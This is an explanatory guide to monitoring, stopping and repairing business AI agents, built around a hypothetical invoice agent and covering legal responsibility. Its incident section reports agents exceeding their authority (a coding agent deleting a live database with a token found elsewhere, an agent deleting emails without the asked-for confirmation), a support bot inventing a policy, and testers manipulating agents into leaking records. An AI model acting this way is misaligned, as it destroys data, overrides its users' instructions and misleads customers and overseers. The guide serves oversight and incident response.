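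Suppose the explanation is that the agent chose order 7731 because its number was on the invoice. The maker can test this by removing the number from a copy of the invoice and running the agent on that copy ten times in the test system. If the agent still chooses order 7731 every time, it could have found the order by the supplier or the amount, and the explanation is incomplete or wrong.

### Failures that leave no error

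Salesforce tells administrators that agent failures rarely look dramatic and are more like "things mostly working, until they don't." It says many of them happen at handoffs. An agent may produce a report or send a message correctly, but if nobody owns the final step and nothing confirms it, the failure goes unnoticed until it becomes a business problem.

Nair gives the example of an agent that searched a customer's own table for similar IT incidents. It worked in the studio, but for real users the search ran under a worker account that had no permission to read the table. The agent found nothing and told users that there were no similar incidents. Every step had the status "completed", so only the empty output revealed the fault. Giving the account one more role fixed it.

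Scott shows how the overall status can hide a failed step. In the sample trace, a flow looked up a customer account, found no rows and reported "OK". The action that had called the flow reported an error because it required a result. The model then went on to another step, and the whole interaction ended as "OK". A dashboard that counts only the overall status would not show this failure, so the maker should also count failed steps and empty results.

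A run can also finish without changing anything. In *How to check if AI Agent Log*, a thread on ServiceNow's forum, a user reports that an agent worked until December 2025, but that the flow then marked its call to the agent as completed even though the record had not changed. This is one unverified report, but comparing the record before and after each run would have exposed the fault on the first day.

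The hardest failure to notice is an action that never starts, for example because its trigger has stopped firing. Nothing runs, so there is no failed run to find. Vivint's agent had a similar problem when it sometimes didn't send satisfaction surveys.

Most built-in alerts react to something that has happened. destinationCRM's *Salesforce Deepens Observability in Agentforce 360* describes alerts for critical errors, slow responses and escalations. Microsoft began a preview of alert rules for agent health on November 28, 2025, according to itelio. ServiceNow warns after three slow responses in a row, where slow means over ten seconds for a model or 300 seconds for a tool by default. Its separate detector for runaway agents only warns by default, and it counts an agent as runaway only after repeated runs on at least 25 records. Administrators can change these limits. None of these alerts would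 go off if an email failed to start a run at the invoice company.

### Counting what goes in and what comes out

Reconciliation can find missing work. It extends the evening comparison of emails and runs to cover results as well. A fixed rule counts the events and their outcomes and reports any difference. The event count has to come from outside the agent. If it came from the agent's own log, an email that never started a run would be missing from both counts, and the totals would still match.

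At the end of a day, the invoice company's figures might be as follows.

| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails in the mailbox | 112 |
| Emails that a clerk confirmed were not invoices | 12 |
| **Invoices to account for** | **100** |
| Payment proposals in the accounting system | 85 |
| Invoices awaiting approval | 4 |
| Invoices escalated to a person | 8 |
| Duplicates stopped | 2 |
| **Invoices accounted for** | **99** |

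If one invoice is missing, its run may have crashed after storing the email's key, or the agent may have sent an escalation to a channel that no longer exists. A clerk should find out which on the same day, because the fault may affect more invoices the next day.

Matching totals can hide two errors that cancel out. If the agent pays one invoice twice and loses another, 100 invoices still produce 100 results. The rule therefore has to match each email's ID to exactly one result, and each proposal made by the agent's account to exactly one run. Invoices in the waiting and escalated groups also need a time limit, because an invoice can be counted correctly every evening and still never be paid.

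If the trigger stops completely, an alarm can report it within an hour or so, before the evening check. The company receives 12 or 13 invoices an hour in an eight-hour day. If they arrive at random, the chance of an hour without any is about four in a million, so an alarm after one empty working hour would rarely be false, except on holidays. For an agent that runs only twice a week, a gap in events is much weaker evidence of a fault. The maker can instead send it a harmless test event each morning, such as an invoice from an unknown supplier, and have a fixed rule check that the agent escalates it within 15 minutes.

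An invoice may also never reach the mailbox. The company can identify some of these missing invoices by listing deliveries that still have no invoice after 30 days.

Someone has to read the result of the reconciliation. Nair recommends a saved list of the last 24 hours' runs that the whole team can open, showing each run's trigger, status, duration and number of steps. An accounts clerk who glances at it each morning may notice that runs that usually take 16 seconds now take two seconds.

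### Working out how much a fault could cost

An invoice that goes to the wrong supplier still counts as one result, so reconciliation won't catch it. The company needs alarms and samples for wrong results, and it can decide how many by estimating its exposure, the amount it could lose before anyone notices a fault:

exposure = runs per day × days until detection × share wrong × loss per error

Suppose a reworded instruction makes the agent mishandle 2% of invoices, nobody notices for three days, and each error costs $1,000. At 100 invoices a day, the company could lose 100 × 3 × 0.02 × $1,000 = $6,000. The $1,000 is deliberately high, because most invoices are smaller and the company usually recovers some of the money.

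The company loses another $2,000 each day the fault goes undetected. If it is willing to lose no more than $2,000 to one fault, it has to notice the fault within a day, so it can't rely on telemetry that may take 24 hours to arrive. Its alarm should run inside the workflow or read the accounting system directly.

An unusual number of invoices stopped by fixed rules is a useful warning sign. Suppose ten of the 100 daily invoices normally stop, as in the table above. If invoices stop independently of one another, 20 or more would stop by chance on about one day in 500. When that happens, a supplier has probably changed its layout or the model has become worse at reading invoices. Two or fewer stopped invoices are about as unlikely and are also worth investigating, because a check may have stopped working.

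To find errors that pass every rule, a person has to check a sample of invoices. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, if 2% of invoices are wrong, the company has to check 149 random ones to have a 95% chance of including at least one error, or about 50 a day for three days. Reviewers already see the 30 or so invoices above $1,000, so they would need to check another 20 small ones a day. At $4 each, that costs $80 a day. If reviewers catch only 80% of the errors they see, the total sample rises from 50 to 62 invoices a day.

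The usual 5% sample is much weaker because it covers only about ten small invoices in three days. If 2% of small invoices are wrong, the sample has less than a 20% chance of including an error. But checking 20 small invoices every day would cost $1,600 a month. The company could check that many for the first week after any change to the agent, when a new fault is most likely, and then return to 5%.

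At the usual error rate of 1%, 149 invoices would contain one or two errors, so finding one doesn't show that the rate has doubled. The reviewer should check whether the errors have something in common, such as the same supplier or the instruction that changed on Monday.

The same calculation applies to work that doesn't get done. A failed trigger affects every invoice, but a short delay may cost only $5 per invoice in clerks' time and late fees, or $1,500 over three days. If an agent passes urgent safety reports to an engineer, a single missed event could cost far more, and waiting for an evening count to reveal it would be reckless.

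### Knowing which agents exist

A company can't monitor an agent it doesn't know about, so it should keep an inventory that lists each agent's owner, purpose, trigger, account, tools, last run and record location. The owner should confirm the entry a few times a year, because people change jobs and agents gain tools.

Microsoft's list of resources for makers describes an inventory of all Copilot Studio agents in an organisation, with their login method, publication status and usage. The Copilot Studio Kit, a set of additional tools, also includes an inventory. Microsoft's *Monitor agents using Agent Inventory in Copilot Studio Kit* warns that the kit's inventory shows only the environments that the connecting account can administer, so a short list may mean that the account has too few permissions. Neither inventory replaces a list that also covers Salesforce, ServiceNow and anything else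 employees have connected.

Agents that nobody approved are harder to find. Microsoft reports that 29% of surveyed employees have used unsanctioned agents and that generative AI tools are involved in 32% of surveyed organisations' data security incidents. But Microsoft sells products for controlling agents, and neither figure measures how many of those agents start by themselves. A company can get better evidence from its own systems by checking which outside services have access to its mailboxes, which accounts create records at night, and which AI subscriptions appear in expense claims. Asking employees also works if they don't expect to be punished for answering.

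The date of the last run helps the company decide which agents to check first. An unclaimed agent that runs 100 times a day could be causing losses now. An agent that hasn't run for a month may be out of use, but its owner should confirm that, because a broken trigger would also stop it from running.

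## Failures in customer and financial systems, and how to stop and repair them

An alarm helps only if someone can then stop the agent and correct what it has done. Published failures give a company some idea of what to prepare for, but few come from low-code platforms. Vivint's missing satisfaction surveys are one of the clearest examples from a live agent. The shortage of reports doesn't mean low-code agents are safer, because a company that pays an invoice twice has little reason to announce it and may record the mistake as a clerical error.

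Three of the six cases below involved agents doing a company's ordinary work. *SaaSpocalypse probably premature* (Shinde, 2026), however, quotes Arundhati Bhattacharya, who heads Salesforce in South Asia, as saying that recent problems with rogue agents occurred on testbeds and not with agents in general use. This may be true of the incidents she had in mind.

The causes fall into five groups: the agent had more authority than its task needed, it misread the situation, it skipped a step, nobody had set a limit, or nothing checked an irreversible action before it took effect. Most of the cases had more than one cause.

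| Case | Kind | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| An office shop sells below cost, 2025 | Trial | Missing limit, omitted step, wrong reading |
| Cursor's support agent invents a policy, April 2025 | Another business agent | Wrong reading, no check before sending |
| Amazon's coding agent disrupts a cost tool, December 2025 | Another business agent | Excess authority |
| A trading agent gives away its holdings, February 2026 | Trial with real money | Wrong reading, missing limit, no check before an irreversible act |
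| An agent deletes a researcher's email, February 2026 | Trial on a real mailbox | Omitted step, excess authority |
| A coding agent deletes PocketOS's database, April 2026 | Another business agent | Excess authority, wrong reading, no check before an irreversible act |

### Authority the task did not need

PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records, lost its live database on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a login didn't work, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token (a digital key that lets software use an account),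 found one in an unrelated file and sent a single delete command to Railway, the hosting company. The volume held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed. Explanations generated after a run are weak evidence of the cause, but nobody disputes what the token allowed.

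Crane noticed almost immediately and alerted Railway within ten minutes. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When Crane wrote the post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Railway did later recover it, as Tom's Hardware confirmed, so the lasting loss was much smaller than the post suggests.

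Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. If the token the agent found had been limited to the staging environment, the agent could not have carried out the deletion.

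Delaying the deletion would also have helped. Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletions sent through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a week later that the delay now covers both routes. Makers should therefore test a safeguard through the route their agent uses. For example, a connector may bypass a confirmation screen that an accounting system shows to clerks.

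The dispute over Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, is also about permissions. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from an institute of chartered accountants, cites a Financial Times report that an Amazon engineer let Kiro try to fix a problem by itself in December 2025. The agent reportedly disrupted a system for exploring cloud costs for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have the same result. ICAEW doesn't report the financial cost or how Amazon noticed the disruption. If Amazon is right, the agent was less at fault than the headlines implied, and a narrower role would have prevented the disruption.

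On low-code platforms, what an agent can do depends largely on its tools. In January, Microsoft (2026) compared a Copilot Studio agent's capabilities to running code in its environment, because a tool call can send an email or change a record. Tenable, a security company, and CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* report that researchers manipulated test agents into disclosing customer records. Tenable's agent also let someone book a free holiday. The tests exposed no real customers. The repair is to limit the lookup tool to the record of the customer who is asking, and to have a fixed rule set the price.

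Some banks block all outside agents. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reported in October 2026 that some agents had apparently attempted actions beyond their users' instructions, although there were no confirmed losses. Many had logged in with passwords customers gave them. The invoice agent never needs the company's bank login, because the accounting system sends the payments.

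### Acting on a wrong reading

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an experimental trading agent named Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency and the goal of turning it into $1 million. The agent could trade, post on X and send money to anyone without approval. Strangers created a currency named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began sending small amounts to users who asked for help.

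SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* summarises Pash's explanation of what went wrong. The agent's session crashed because a tool's name was too long. After the restart, the agent still had its notes but had lost the information that it already owned millions of coins. It bought a few more to give away, checked its balance, found 52 million and treated them all as the new purchase. It then sent them all, instead of about $300 worth, to a user who had asked for money for an uncle's medical treatment.

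The agent itself announced the mistake in a post that ForkLog reproduces. The coins were worth about $441,000 at the quoted price, but the recipient reportedly sold them within 15 minutes for about $40,000. The lower figure is a better estimate of what the agent could have sold them for that day, because there weren't enough buyers at the quoted price.

The agent did check the balance, so an instruction to check it would not have prevented this. The agent would have found the right amount by subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance afterwards. A limit of $500 per gift, set in the wallet and not in the instructions, would have stopped the transfer whatever the agent concluded.

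Cursor's support agent had far less authority. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, used it to answer customers' emails. In April 2025, users who switched between devices found themselves logged out, and some asked why. The agent, which signed its emails "Sam", replied that this was expected under a new login policy, which did not exist.

*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the error became known after a user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit. Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, but the article gives no number. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

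Goldman distinguishes this support bot from autonomous agents that complete tasks, but it still caused harm by sending an email without review. The false reply also concealed a real fault, because the agent told customers who reported a bug that everything was working as intended. A fixed rule could have allowed the agent to describe a policy only by inserting text from the company's published policies, and escalated the case if none applied. Several similar complaints in one day should also go to an engineer, whatever the agent replied.

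### Omitted steps and missing limits

Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted emails from her inbox without asking. ICAEW reports that she had tested it on a dummy inbox first, and that her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction. She stopped it by switching off her computer. Giving the agent an account that couldn't delete mail would have prevented the loss. An approval step outside the model would not have depended on the agent retaining her instruction.

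Anthropic's shop lost money more gradually. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the agent could choose stock, set prices and negotiate with customers on Slack. It quoted prices without researching them, sold metal cubes below cost, handed out discount codes and gave some items away. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

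The customers were Anthropic employees, who noticed the mistakes and often encouraged them. One asked why the agent offered a 25% employee discount when almost every customer was an employee. The agent announced an end to discount codes but resumed them within days. OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos*, an entry in an international incident monitor, reports a loss of more than $200, though its summary is marked as AI-generated. A checkout that rejected prices below cost would have prevented the worst sales, and a fixed template could have supplied the payment account.

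*Project Vend*, Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, describes a shop whose agent could now see what each item had cost and was instructed to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic counts these procedures among its most effective changes. Anthropic also gave the agent no way to make payments, so a person had to check each purchase. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic had also switched to newer models, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the procedures.

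Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager to approve financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Both agents used the same model. Both were also ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.

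Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later persuaded the shop agent to give goods away. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, another AI-generated summary, reports losses of more than $1,000 across offices and newsrooms. A limit on discounts alone would not have covered refunds and credits, so a company should set a single daily limit that covers everything an agent can give away.

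### A wrong batch of invoice payments

The invoice agent has tighter limits than these agents, but it can still make incorrect payments that pass every rule. Suppose its maker finds that it has been missing invoices titled "Bill". On Monday morning the maker rewords an instruction so that the model treats any request for payment as an invoice, but doesn't repeat the tests.

Payment reminders now count as invoices. Each reminder has its own number, so the duplicate check finds nothing. The reminder also lists the same goods at the same price as the original invoice, so it matches the purchase order, which the purchasing department hasn't closed yet. A second check that compared the order and amount would have stopped the reminder, but the maker never added one.

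Over the next three days, the agent processes 21 reminders as invoices. Sixteen are for $1,000 or less, and the company pays them all in its daily payment runs at 4 p.m. The other five go to reviewers, who reject four and approve one for $2,400. The company has paid 17 invoices twice, at a cost of $8,800.

The evening reconciliation doesn't reveal the problem, because every reminder leads to a recorded result. One sign of it is that clerks now mark only five emails a day as something other than invoices, when they usually mark about 12. Another is that reviewers have rejected four proposals in three days, when one would be normal, but each reviewer treated the duplicate as an isolated case.

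At 10:20 on Thursday, a supplier phones to say it received $640 twice. The clerk finds the run number in the description of the second payment, opens the record and sees that the email was a reminder.

### Stopping the agent

The clerk calls the colleague on duty for the agent, and that colleague turns off the trigger at 10:25. The person on duty should not always be the agent's maker, who may be on holiday. Whoever is on duty needs permission to turn off the trigger wherever it runs, which for many Copilot Studio agents is in Power Automate.

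Unpublishing the agent would remove only the part that reads invoices and explains mismatches, because the trigger and the fixed steps are in the workflow. The workflow could still start on every email and fail when it called the agent, leaving a stored key and an unprocessed invoice each time. Runs that had already passed the reading step could still create payment proposals. Managers could still approve requests in their inboxes, and the accounting system would still pay the existing drafts at 4 p.m. A second copy of the agent in another environment would also keep running.

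The colleague next cancels the two runs still active at 10:25 and notes how far each one got, because cancelling a run doesn't undo what it has already written. One has stored its email's key but created nothing, and the other has created a proposal. The colleague also suspends the open approval requests and asks the accounting system's administrator to leave the agent's drafts out of that day's payment run. Some of those drafts are correct, but few invoices are due the same day, so the delay should do little harm.

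The administrator then blocks the agent's account in the accounting system. Disabling it only in the company directory may not be enough, since some systems keep accepting a login they have already issued until it expires. If the agent used the credentials of the accountant who made it, the company would have to remove that login from each of the agent's connections or lock the accountant out as well. The company should also revoke any other keys the agent could have found, since PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task.

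If the company suspects an attack, it should revoke the agent's access before ending its runs, even though some runs may stop halfway. It should not delete the agent, because that could remove settings and records that investigators need.

Yue could stop her agent by switching off the computer it ran on, but the invoice agent runs on the vendor's servers, so turning off the accountant's laptop would not stop it. The company should practise the whole procedure in a test environment and time it from the decision to stop until the last change to any record. The practice run also shows what unpublishing does on the company's platform and whether one agent can be stopped without stopping all of them.

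With 12 or 13 invoices arriving an hour, a ten-minute delay in stopping the agent lets about two more through, so the company can take a few minutes to confirm that something is wrong. At PocketOS, the damage was complete after nine seconds, too quickly for any stopping procedure to help. A single destructive action has to be controlled by a permission, limit or delay set in advance, because stopping an agent only limits mistakes it repeats.

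### Holding the invoices that keep arriving

Suppliers keep emailing invoices while the trigger is off. If the company restarts the agent at noon on Friday, about 120 invoices will have arrived in the meantime. Some triggers resume from the last event they processed, so all 120 could start runs at once. Others respond only to events that occur while they are on, and would miss these invoices.

The company shouldn't rely on either behaviour. A fixed rule can list every email that has arrived since 10:25 on Thursday, with its ID and arrival time. Before the restart, the maker adds a filter that excludes those emails from the trigger, and a separate workflow later passes them to the agent in batches of 20.

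Fifteen invoices are due within a few days, so clerks process them by hand and record each email's key as finished to keep the agent from paying the invoice again. They also take over the two invoices whose runs the colleague cancelled, after checking the accounting system for anything each run had already created.

### Finding everything the fault affected

The company learned of one double payment when the supplier called. To find the rest, it searches for every run that used Monday's wording. The audit trail records which version of the instructions each run used, so a filter on version 10 returns all 341 runs: 318 real invoices and 23 reminders, including two from Thursday morning.

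To find the reminders, a fixed rule compares each run with earlier invoices and flags 27 that match one on order and total. A clerk reads these and identifies 23 as reminders. The other four are genuine invoices for repeat deliveries, and reversing all 27 automatically would have left four suppliers unpaid.

The remaining 314 runs used the same wording and could contain errors of another kind. Reading them all at four minutes each would take about 21 hours, so the company checks a random 60, which takes four hours. If all 60 are correct, the company can be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the rest are wrong. If the clerk finds even one new kind of error, the company should search all 314 for it.

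The list must also include changes that followed from the wrong payments. An old workflow may have closed purchase orders when the agent drafted a second payment. The company may have claimed sales tax twice or reported spending that never happened.

| What happened to the reminder | Number | Total | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer rejected it | 4 | None paid | Keep the records |
| It is waiting for approval | 1 | $1,900 | Cancel the request |
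| The agent drafted a payment, but the company has not paid | 1 | $350 | Cancel the draft and keep its record |
| The company paid, and owes the supplier for another invoice | 11 | $4,700 | Deduct the amount from the next payment, if the supplier agrees |
| The company paid, and owes the supplier nothing else | 6 | $4,100 | Ask for the money back |

### Correcting the accounts

Once the money has left the bank, the company can't correct the mistake by deleting the payment from its accounts. The bank statement would still show the payment, and the accounts would no longer record that the supplier owes the money back. An auditor also couldn't see what had happened.

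Accountants therefore correct such mistakes with compensating actions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones. The entries below are for the supplier that received $640 twice. A negative total in the "owed to supplier" column means that the supplier owes the company money.

| Entry | Cost of goods | Owed to supplier | Bank balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company records the real invoice | +$640 | +$640 | |
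| The company pays it | | −$640 | −$640 |
| The agent records the reminder as an invoice | +$640 | +$640 | |
| The company pays it | | −$640 | −$640 |
| A clerk reverses the false invoice | −$640 | −$640 | |
| The supplier returns the money | | +$640 | +$640 |
| **Total** | **$640** | **$0** | **−$640** |

After the reversing entry, the accounts show the correct cost of $640 and, until the refund arrives, $640 owed by the supplier. If the supplier instead deducts the $640 from a later invoice for $900, the deduction settles the debt and the company pays only the remaining $260. The clerk should also reverse any sales tax on the false invoice. If the company has already closed the accounts for that month, the correction normally goes into the current month.

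Repairs also need safeguards, because if two clerks reverse the same entry, the accounts will be wrong in the other direction. Each reversal should include the number of the entry it corrects, and the accounting system should reject a second reversal with the same number. One clerk can prepare the list of corrections and another can approve it.

The invoice agent should not repair its own mistakes. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after an error and sometimes make things worse while trying to fix it. The agent would also have to read the same reminders again, and it has no permission to reverse entries. Once a person has approved the list, a fixed workflow can make the entries.

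Getting the money back depends mostly on the suppliers. The company can ask its bank to recall a payment, but shouldn't count on the recall working. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reported in November that Chase had warned customers that authorised transactions might not be reversible. That warning was about outside agents using customers' accounts, but the company's bank may reasonably treat the 17 payments as authorised too, because they came from the accounting system in the normal way.

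If every supplier returns the money, the company's main loss is staff time. Correcting the 17 payments at 20 minutes each takes almost six hours and costs $340. The sample of 60 adds $240. Running a few old reminders through the test copy on Monday would have cost far less.

Other failures are harder to offset. The *Agent Behavioral Incident Response Playbook*, a guide to incidents with Microsoft agents, covers unauthorised access to data as well as unwanted actions. The company can't reverse a disclosure the way it reverses an invoice, so it has to find out who received the data and ask them to delete it. After a false email such as Cursor's, the company needs to send a correction to everyone who received it, including those who believed it and never complained.

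Restoring data can also create mismatches between systems. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its database was missing some newer customers whom the payment service Stripe was still billing. Crane expected reconciling the records to take weeks. A company that restores an old copy should compare it with every connected system before resuming normal work. If the lost data turns up later, someone also has to merge it with whatever people have entered since.

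### Telling those affected

The company contacts the 17 suppliers on Thursday afternoon, as soon as it has checked the list. Each message gives the original invoice number, both payment dates and the amount, and asks whether the supplier prefers to return the money or deduct it from a later invoice. Suppliers should return the money to the account it came from, which protects them if a fraudster learns of the mistake and sends a similar request with different bank details. A clerk phones the supplier that received $2,400 because that is the largest sum.

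These messages should come from a person or a fixed template, because the agent could easily add a plausible explanation that nobody has checked, as Cursor's did. The supplier who reported the mistake should get a personal reply confirming that the company has stopped what caused it.

Colleagues need different information. Purchasing has to know which orders to reopen, and whoever plans the company's cash needs the amount and likely date of the refunds. Reviewers should learn that the four duplicates they rejected had a common cause, so that next time they report the problem when they see a second duplicate. If the stoppage will delay payment of any invoices, the accounts team should tell those suppliers before the due date.

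### Restarting

The maker restores the previous wording, includes the comparison on order and amount, and adds several reminders to the permanent test cases. Invoices titled "Bill" go to a clerk until a new instruction has passed all the tests. Someone else reviews the changes, because the maker approved the last change alone.

At noon on Friday, the administrator unblocks the agent's account while the trigger is still off. The separate workflow then passes the first 20 of the roughly 105 remaining invoices to the agent, and a clerk reviews every proposal, whatever the amount. If all 20 are correct, the workflow sends the other batches at 20-minute intervals. The maker turns on the trigger last, with the filter set to exclude everything that arrived before the restart. For the next week, clerks check 20 small invoices a day and compare the number of emails that aren't invoices with the usual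 12.

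## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

The invoice company was able to correct its double payments within two days partly because someone was on duty for the agent and had permission to stop it. Because an agent can't answer for its own mistakes, a company has to decide who will answer for them before the agent goes live, and find out what the law, its auditors and its contracts require of those people.

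### Who answers for what inside the company

Each responsibility needs one named person and a deputy. If the agent's owner is listed only as "the finance team", staff may not know who should respond when a supplier phones about a double payment. The invoice company might divide the responsibilities like this.

| Responsibility | Person | What that person decides |
|---|---|---|
| The process | Head of accounts | Whether an agent may handle invoices, and how much the company can afford to lose to one fault |
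| The agent | A named accounts employee | Its instructions, tests and alarms, and when to stop it |
| Its access | The accounting system's administrator | What its account may read and write |
| The approvals | Finance director | The $1,000 limit, who reviews, and whether the reviewers catch enough errors |

The finance director is responsible for the last row because the head of accounts approves some of the large invoices and shouldn't be the only judge of how well that review works.

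In *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026), the law firm Sidley advises companies that someone also has to settle what decision-makers must know about how the AI produced the material in front of them. For instance, a manager who approves a $4,300 invoice should know that a model read the total from a scan.

Platforms tend to make the maker the owner by default, through the login or the sponsor's entry in the directory. The maker knows the agent best and should usually help look after it. But an accountant who built an agent can't decide for the company that a $2,000 loss is acceptable, or require the purchasing department to announce changes to its workflows. The maker also has an interest in the agent looking successful. Building an agent takes so little time that someone may have made five before anyone asks who will maintain them.

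When the maker leaves, a new login keeps the agent running, but someone also has to take over responsibility for it. Before the maker's last day, the successor should run the test cases, practise stopping the agent, review the open escalations and then accept responsibility in writing. The maker should write down the agent's known weaknesses, such as the suppliers whose invoices it often misreads. If nobody has accepted responsibility by the last day, the company should turn off the trigger and have clerks process the invoices. The same applies when the maker is promoted or goes on long leave, which is easier to overlook because the maker's account still works.

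### How the law treats an act nobody reviewed

A company usually can't escape a contract by pointing out that no employee saw it. Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Minnesota's version, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Automated Transactions*, provides that the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Other law still determines the contract's terms, so ordinary rules on matters such as fraud and consumer protection apply.

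The 1999 law was written for simpler software. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template from the United Nations trade-law commission that countries can enact, expressly covers systems with unpredictable output. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding who is responsible for a system's act, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the model law attributes the act to the person who uses the system to perform it, and an unexpected result alone does not change this. UNCITRAL's guide to the model law lists factors for identifying this person, including who deploys the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the act. For the invoice agent, these factors would probably all point to the company, not the platform vendor.

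Suppose the company later lets the agent write to suppliers without approval. A supplier bills $4,300 for a $3,400 order, and the agent replies that the company accepts the higher price. Under the model law, the company has accepted it. An optional article would free the company from that acceptance, but only if the company could not reasonably have expected the agent's act and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. The company would struggle to meet the first condition, since anyone who has tested a language model expects it to make some mistakes. It would also struggle with the second, because the supplier could claim to have believed the acceptance at $4,300. The supplier could hardly claim that if it had typed $43,000 by mistake.

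UNCITRAL's guide describes attribution as identifying the person behind the output and leaves the legal consequences to other rules, so attribution doesn't settle who finally pays. When the invoice agent's error led to a second payment of $640, the payment was legally the company's, but the supplier generally still has to return money it received by mistake.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known case in which a company had to pay for an automated statement. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied within the 90 days and received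 no refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, which covered $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

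The case decided less than commentators sometimes claim. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on one of them. It did not hold that the chatbot had made a binding promise. A company that could show thorough tests and prompt corrections would have a stronger defense than Air Canada, which offered very little evidence and did not even submit the contract terms it relied on. The airline also didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved a language model. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the tribunal's reasoning would fit an agent that emails customers unattended, like the Cursor support agent that invented a login policy.

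### A decision delegated to ChatGPT

A US federal court considered a similar excuse in a case over more than 1,400 humanities grants. The government cancelled the grants in April 2025, after an official of the Department of Government Efficiency had entered grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked it to say, in under 120 characters, whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum's exhibition and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany.

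In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. Judge McMahon (2026) rejected this argument in May, reasoning that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" because officials had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The judge found no evidence of meaningful review. The government could not name any grant that the official had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning.

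The ruling concerned the US Constitution's limits on government, and it does not decide when a company is liable for an agent's error. Sidley nevertheless considers the principle broadly applicable, and its practical points apply well to business agents. The officials never defined "DEI" for the model, although the outcome depended on the term. A maker who asks an agent to flag "risky" suppliers without defining the word would repeat that mistake.

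The prompts and outputs also became central evidence. According to Sidley, the government didn't hand over some of the ChatGPT material at first, and that material later confirmed that the government had made misrepresentations to the court. A company in a dispute should therefore stop deleting the agent's records, including any automatic deletion on the platform. It should also expect a court to look for signs that reviewers sometimes rejected the agent's work. The invoice company could point to the planted errors that its reviewers rejected.

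### When the law requires a person

Contract law lets an agent act without a person, but European law restricts some decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

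Having an employee approve an agent's decision doesn't necessarily take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for how likely people were to repay a loan, and argued that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation could count as the decision if a clerk almost always follows it. The approval gate therefore needs a reviewer with the time, information and authority to reach a different result.

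The UK loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies can make significant decisions solely by automated means on more legal grounds than before, though restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a token approval is a weak defence in the UK too.

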